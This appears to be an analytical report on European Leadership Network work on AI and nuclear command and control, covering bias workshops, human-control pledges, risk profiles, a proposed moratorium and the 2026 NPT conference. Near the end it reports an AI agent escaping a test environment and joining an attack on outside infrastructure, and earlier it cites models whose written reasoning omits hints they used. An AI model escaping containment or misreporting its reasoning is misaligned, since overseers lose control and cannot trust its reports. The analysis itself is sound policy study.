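This is the closest the ELN has come to testing its checklist, yet the report does not compare the results of the rounds. It omits the number of participants, the groups' decisions and whether the warnings made escalation less common. Even with that information, practice alone could explain an improvement, because every group got the warnings last, after playing the same crisis twice. Varying the order between groups would have helped to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of practice.

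The report organises its account of the discussions around seven biases. Pogrebna and Paul link each bias to a stage of a nuclear decision.

| Stage | Bias | How it could mislead a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Perceptual bias | Expectations fill the gaps in ambiguous data |
| Interpretation | Inherent bad faith | A genuine peace offer looks like a trick |
| Interpretation | Peaceful defensive images | Our mobilisation is defensive, but the same move by them is aggressive |
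| Deliberation | Interpersonal bias | Nobody challenges a senior or confident speaker |
| Deliberation | Worst-case thinking | Acting "just in case" feels safer than waiting |
| Decision | Illusion of control | Leaders think they can escalate a little and then stop |
| Decision | Overconfidence | Leaders trust their judgement or their equipment too much |

The main finding is that AI acts as a "bias modulator" that can strengthen or weaken a bias. A low estimate of the chance of war might tempt a leader to take more risks, particularly if it appears on a polished dashboard. A tool that displayed the uncertainty in its estimates or offered other explanations could have the opposite effect. Participants described selective trust, in which people accept the machine's output when it matches their views and ignore it when it does not. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. Few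 groups identified moments when users would stop to ask what assumptions were built into the model or how they would notice an error.

Selective trust is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the executive summary suggests. According to the summary, the workshop showed it, but much of the text records participants' ideas about how real leaders might behave. Several of the biases came up in conversation before the simulation began, so the tool cannot have produced them. Pogrebna and Paul also treat the close match with existing theory as empirical support, although some participants were behavioural scientists who presumably knew the theory already. The European Leadership Network's *Getting deterrence right*, a related project on Russian nuclear thinking, has a more promising design, which compares simulated crises in which a bias is present, amplified or removed.

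### Requests to governments and fail-safe reviews

Bianco and Paul had specific requests for five groups:

- NPT members should issue a joint statement on the combined risks and set up a working group, with one co-chair from a nuclear-weapon state and one from a state without nuclear weapons.
- The P5 Process, the P5's regular talks, should add the effects of EDTs on NC3 to its discussions of nuclear doctrine.
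- The Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states that promotes practical steps towards disarmament, should decide which GSA measures to prioritise and which risks belong in fail-safe reviews.
- Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND), a forum for states with and without nuclear weapons, should have its subgroup on interim risk reduction assess whether the framework is feasible.
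- NATO should make technological complexity a separate priority, led by the secretary general's advisory group on EDTs.

The European Leadership Network also lists NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discuss nuclear policy, as a target for its campaign.

No government or international body appears to have publicly adopted the framework. The ELN's 2025 and 2026 reports name none, and both still describe the campaign as something the project "will develop". A ministry may have used the questions without disclosing it.

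Governments have shown more interest in the general subject. Fourteen states sponsored the Stockholm Initiative's 2025 working paper for NPT members, *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament*, including Germany, which funds the ELN project. The paper is weak evidence of ELN influence, because the initiative had already called for research on new technologies in 2022, two years before the framework came out.

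There has been more progress on fail-safe reviews, in which a nuclear-armed state examines its own safeguards against the unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. The GSA Framework recommends them for both malfunctions and cyber attacks. The United States carried one out under President Joe Biden, but had begun it before the framework appeared. As of April 2025, the other four recognised nuclear powers had not done the same.

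The ELN has tried to change that. Its *From Risk to Reduction* reports that it and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) held fail-safe workshops with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom. This approach at least reaches experts in India and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT. In the 2025 ELN brief *Guarding the unthinkable*, Julia Berghofer asks France to be more open about its safety measures at NPT meetings and Britain to tell its public and Parliament more. She also suggests that the P3 submit a joint NPT paper and share insights with NATO allies. These requests are smaller than the 2024 ones and probably more realistic, since a government can explain how it conducts reviews without publishing the findings.

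### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

The Review Conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026, was the best opportunity so far for the NPT requests. Several governments had already raised the subject. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* records that, at a preparatory meeting in 2025, Thailand warned that AI in nuclear command could cause "catastrophic escalation" and Brazil said it would make nuclear use more likely.

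An early draft of the 2026 outcome document called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapon systems, which is close to one of the GSA guardrails. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reported that the draft of 21 May removed this wording and kept only a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. Even the unadopted draft from the 2022 conference went further than the 21 May draft. According to *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, it would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to steps to understand and minimise their vulnerabilities to new technologies.

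Sethi and Samudra (2026), who work for APLN, report in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that the wording on human control had unusually broad support, including from the Non-Aligned Movement, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea, but was removed after Russia called it unnecessary. They conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. Russia is the only objector they name, so this is a guess about most of those states. The five recognised nuclear powers did, however, cooperate to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text, as Flatoff and Kimball (2026) reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

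The conference then failed to agree on an outcome document, for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball trace the deadlock largely to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran rejected. AI was not the main reason. The next preparatory meeting is due in 2028 and the next Review Conference in 2031, well into the period the GSA Framework was meant to help governments prepare for.

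## 2023 to 2026: AI in nuclear command and control

Alice Saltini concentrated on AI, while her colleagues at the ELN studied combinations of technologies. Her November 2023 report compares how the P5 might use AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and proposes a moratorium on the riskiest uses. Later ELN publications mostly favour smaller steps, such as backup systems, better hotlines and more time for leaders to decide.

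### How the P5 view AI

For the study, the ELN commissioned non-governmental experts to survey the Chinese, French, Russian and British debates. The material on the United States came from separate research in public documents. The experts presented their findings at a first workshop. A second workshop brought together analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and company representatives, with experts from all five countries, for two table-top exercises. Participants talked through an imaginary crisis in which they believed that an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command, control and communications or was using AI-enhanced tools.

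Saltini reports five observations from the exercises:

1. **Information overload.** AI added to the flood of data, and many participants went back to traditional systems for both early warning and analysis.
2. **Confirmation bias.** People were readier to accept the AI's advice if it matched what they already believed.
3. **Automation bias.** Some participants, notably younger ones, tended to trust the AI's output.
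4. **Interpretability.** Participants wanted to understand the AI's reasoning, because they could often judge its reliability only after the crisis was over.
5. **Independent verification.** They wanted separate early-warning systems that did not all depend on the same AI data.

Some participants avoided the AI while others trusted it too readily. Both problems are plausible, but Saltini does not report how many people took part or how many behaved in each way, so readers cannot tell which was more common. The age difference could reflect only a few people. Independent verification has the strongest support from outside the exercises, since ground radars provided it during the 1983 false alarm.

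The surveys found that all five states think AI could help with intelligence, early warning, decision support and communications. All five also fear that a rival will adopt advanced AI first, and recognise that operators could trust false or manipulated data too much. None appears to want a machine to decide on nuclear use.

The five states' nuclear doctrines may lead them to use AI differently. China says it would never use nuclear weapons first, so Saltini expects it to be most interested in AI that helps it detect an attack and retaliate. The other four do not rule out first use and might value fast decision support more. These are inferences from doctrine, so they are weak evidence of what any of the five is building.

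There is too little public information to settle the matter. Saltini lists sources on five uses of AI, from early warning to secure communications. She found official American sources for all five, official Chinese sources for three and no official Russian sources for any. Her account of Russia therefore depends on specialists' writing, and Russia's 2025 ruling against the ELN has made those specialists harder to consult. Even official French and British documents mostly discuss military AI in general and avoid discussing its role in nuclear weapons.

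### "Human in the loop" and the pledges on human control

The biggest disagreement is over what "human in the loop" means. The narrow definition requires only that a person authorise the launch, while the broader one also requires people to control the steps that lead to the decision, such as judging whether a warning is real. Under the narrow definition, a president with a few minutes to choose would still count as being in the loop even if software had detected an apparent attack, classified it as genuine and ranked the possible responses.

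The United States has used the broader definition. Its 2022 nuclear policy review promised human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Saltini places Britain and France close to this position. As of 2023, Chinese officials had stressed human control of weapons generally but had not addressed AI in nuclear weapons. The extent of human control in Russia's system was still debated at that time.

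The main pledges to date differ in how much they cover:

| Date | Nuclear-armed states | What should stay under human control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| September 2024 | France, United Kingdom, United States, Pakistan | The same, in a non-binding document from a summit in Seoul on military AI |
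| November 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the document. Two months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the narrower wording, which does not cover the information that leads to a decision.

Russia has made no comparable pledge. The closest it has come is a December 2024 remark by Sergei Karakaev, who commands its land-based strategic missiles. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as calling it "currently impractical" to replace a human in decisions on nuclear use, wording that leaves room for a later change of position. At the 2026 NPT Review Conference, Russia called a passage on human control unnecessary.

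Su and colleagues, writing for SIPRI, found that the P5 broadly accept human control as an unwritten norm but have never formally declared it together. No state has fully explained which actions are "critical". A joint declaration would still be worth having, mainly because it would commit Russia. But as Saltini pointed out in 2025, there is no simple way to check that a state is keeping such a promise.

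Some non-nuclear states have raised a different objection, that promising human control of nuclear weapons could make their use by humans seem legitimate. In November 2023 the United States removed a passage on nuclear weapons from its political declaration on military AI, reportedly to attract these states, including members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty's members have since moved closer to the human-control position. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, 75 countries that are committed to abolishing nuclear weapons urged the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

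### A risk profile without scores

Saltini wanted governments to judge each use of AI separately, because the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. Her risk profile starts with five technological factors:

- **Transparency:** how well people can understand the way the model reaches an answer
- **Generalisability:** how many kinds of task it can handle
- **Performance:** how well it does them
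- **Scalability:** how much it improves with more data and computing power
- **Reliability:** how prone it is to confident errors ("hallucinations"), cyber attacks and behaviour that conflicts with human aims

The profile then covers where a state would use the model and how independently the model would work. The four levels of impact are low for monitoring equipment, moderate for analysing sensor data, high for suggesting courses of action in a crisis, and very high for autonomous retaliation. The three levels of autonomy are light automation of a single task, partial automation in which people take the crucial decisions, and full autonomy.

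Suppose a country considers using one language model for two jobs:

| | Monitoring equipment | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Opaque, versatile, sometimes confidently wrong | The same |
| Impact | Low | High |
| Autonomy | Light | Partial |
| Possible result of an error | A technician checks a radar that works, or misses a fault | A leader chooses from a misleading list of options |

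The profile shows that the second job is riskier, but a state can't use it to determine whether either job is acceptable, because Saltini gives no scores, weights for the factors, or threshold above which a state should refuse. She presents the profile as a first version for governments to develop.

Scoring systems numerically would not be straightforward. If officials rated technological risk from 1 to 5, impact from 1 to 4 and autonomy from 1 to 3, the crisis adviser might get 4, 3 and 2, a total of 9. A simple, fully transparent program that launches missiles automatically would get 1, 4 and 3, a total of 8, and would therefore look safer. Multiplying the ratings gives the same ranking, 24 against 12. A usable scoring system would have to forbid some uses regardless of their score.

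Saltini reasonably argues that more capable models bring new risks, but better performance may mean fewer mistakes. The profile also does not explain how to weigh these two effects.

In 2023, Saltini was writing about models that mostly answered questions, whereas current ones also work as agents with access to software tools. The profile does not record which other systems a model can reach. An agent that monitors equipment might look low-risk, but much less so if it can also change settings or access other parts of the network.

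### Could the moratorium ever end?

Saltini mainly proposed that the P5 stop integrating the riskiest models, particularly large language models, into the areas of NC3 where errors would matter most. Elsewhere in the report, the ban seems to cover all of NC3. The language model in the example could monitor equipment under the narrower reading but not the broader one, and it could not advise a leader under either.

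The report proposes keeping the moratorium until the models become "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks are solved. In the ELN's web summary of the study, Saltini instead says the pause would last until there is an agreed framework for assessing risk. Diplomats could agree on such a framework while the models remained opaque, whereas the models might never become fully interpretable.

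Researchers have made progress since 2023, when Saltini wrote that work on interpretability had produced no considerable results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced some of the internal steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. They found, for example, that it chose rhyming words before writing the lines that ended with them. But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tools may have improved since, but "entirely" is a very demanding standard for a model with billions of internal connections.

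Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may be incomplete. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. An officer relying on such reasoning could be reassured by an explanation that left out what had determined the advice.

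In her 2025 brief, Saltini argues that making large models interpretable reduces their performance. This is often true when engineers keep a model simple so that it can be interpreted. It is less true of methods that examine a finished model, because they need not change it. The main weakness of these methods is that their explanations are incomplete.

Verification would be even harder. Satellite images show missile silos but not which software runs in a command bunker. Inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret systems, and the state could install a different model after they left. The P5 would also have to agree on a test for full interpretability, and no accepted test exists.

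Even a perfectly understood system can be wrong, so leaders would still need independent evidence, as Petrov did in 1983. Governments should therefore judge the moratorium as an indefinite ban. There is a good case for such a ban on advice about nuclear use, where the possible harm is enormous and a model would have hardly any real experience to learn from, but the case is much weaker for maintenance.

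Su and colleagues doubt that states would give up the military advantages of AI by accepting blanket bans on its capabilities. They suggest rules for behaviour instead, citing the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea. They also propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which they think could be achieved early. This may be optimistic, since Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that such a ban might cover.

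### The EU brief and Firebreaks

Saltini's February 2025 brief for the EU proposes thresholds instead of repeating the call for a moratorium. The thresholds are based on the principle that an AI failure should never lead to catastrophe. For example, Saltini considers an opaque image-recognition model very risky if an early-warning system depends on it alone, but potentially useful if its main flaws are under control and independent systems check its results.

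This is a more practical standard than full interpretability. Engineers could feed false outputs into the system and see whether people and backups catch them. They could not rule out a disastrous failure, but they could find weaknesses without fully understanding the model.

The brief makes three requests of the EU:

- lead international discussion of AI and nuclear risk, possibly with a task force to prepare for the next summit on military AI
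- get AI onto the NPT agenda, including through a working paper for the 2026 Review Conference
- pay for research on which uses of AI could cause nuclear escalation

The research request is the most realistic. Saltini argues that the AI Act puts the EU in a good position to lead, but the act excludes systems used only for military purposes. France, the EU's only nuclear-armed member, controls its own arsenal. The EU can organise meetings and fund studies, but has little power over how any state runs its nuclear forces.

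Firebreaks, the European Leadership Network's joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, is looking for more specific measures. According to the project, keeping a human in the loop is necessary but would not prevent every kind of accident. Specialists in AI and nuclear operations will draw up a list of policies and test them in table-top exercises set in the United States. Experts on other nuclear-armed states will then consider whether the policies would work there.

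The ELN's job is mainly to find those experts through its European contacts. These contacts should help most with Britain and France, and probably less with China, India and Pakistan. Russia will be especially difficult. The Carnegie Corporation funds the project. The project's page does not list any results yet.

### The Rome Declaration and more time to decide

The Rome Declaration came out of a meeting of more than 200 people at the Vatican and in Rome from 14 to 16 July 2026. Participants included Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026). More than 30 laureates were in Rome, according to *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* (Taboada and Torres Fonseca, 2026).

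CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026) reports that the signatories included Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and former political leaders. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) names two of them, former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege. Staff from AI companies attended the meeting, but the published declaration does not list its signatories, so their attendance does not show that they signed. The declaration does not bind any government.

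The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. It also calls for fail-safe reviews, lower alert levels and a move away from launching on warning. "Reckless" is a weak word for a treaty because every government will consider its own use careful.

In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin takes the idea of a treaty seriously but would not wait for one. He wants to adapt existing measures that give leaders more time. Weapons taken off high alert take longer to launch. Hotlines let leaders ask what is happening, and advance notice of exercises makes leaders less likely to mistake them for preparations for an attack.

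Gryazin also defines human control more precisely than the official pledges do. Leaders should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to question its assumptions and confidence, and have the time and authority to ignore it. A government could test this in an exercise without first solving interpretability.

Several of his measures, like some of the GSA guardrails, need cooperation from rivals. One of his models is the Vienna Document, under which European states share military information and consult when tensions rise. Ukraine used it in February 2022 to ask Russia to explain its troop build-up, but Russia did not reply. Fail-safe reviews and tighter limits on what AI tools can access are easier to start with because a state can do both alone.

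To support those limits, Gryazin cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and accessed outside infrastructure. This was apparently the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The incident shows why a state should not rely on a model's instructions or a supposedly isolated network as its only barrier, though, as Gryazin acknowledges, it does not show that AI could penetrate nuclear command systems.

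### The role of AI companies

In *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?*, published by the European Leadership Network in June 2026, Oliver Meier argues that AI companies will be little help. He criticises a speech that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave at the Vatican in response to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Olah said that money, geopolitics and ambition sometimes conflict with doing the right thing, and that outsiders must hold companies to account. Meier considers this an evasion of responsibility and objects that Olah did not mention war. He concludes that governments and international organisations must impose the rules.

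A seven-minute speech is weak evidence about a whole industry, and Olah's point about incentives supports Meier's conclusion, because voluntary promises are not enough if commercial pressure can override good intentions. Meier also acknowledges that Anthropic refused a US government demand to abandon its principles on human control in warfare, though he criticises the company for supporting the US war against Iran. The refusal shows that a supplier can sometimes set limits. But a government can look for a less demanding supplier, and a company may not be able to see how its model is used on a secret network.

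The best argument for involving companies is that they know things governments need to know, such as how they trained a model and where it tends to fail. Saltini therefore wanted them to join unofficial talks between nuclear powers. Gryazin wants governments to make the rules and developers to provide transparency, access for testing and systems that operators can monitor and stop. This is compatible with most of Meier's argument, but not with his headline advice to "count the private sector out".

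Clarke reports that on 29 July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Their appeal was about AI research in general, but nuclear weapons raise an extra difficulty for Meier's approach, because the governments that would have to regulate military AI include those that own the weapons, and they have yet to agree even on a joint statement about human control.
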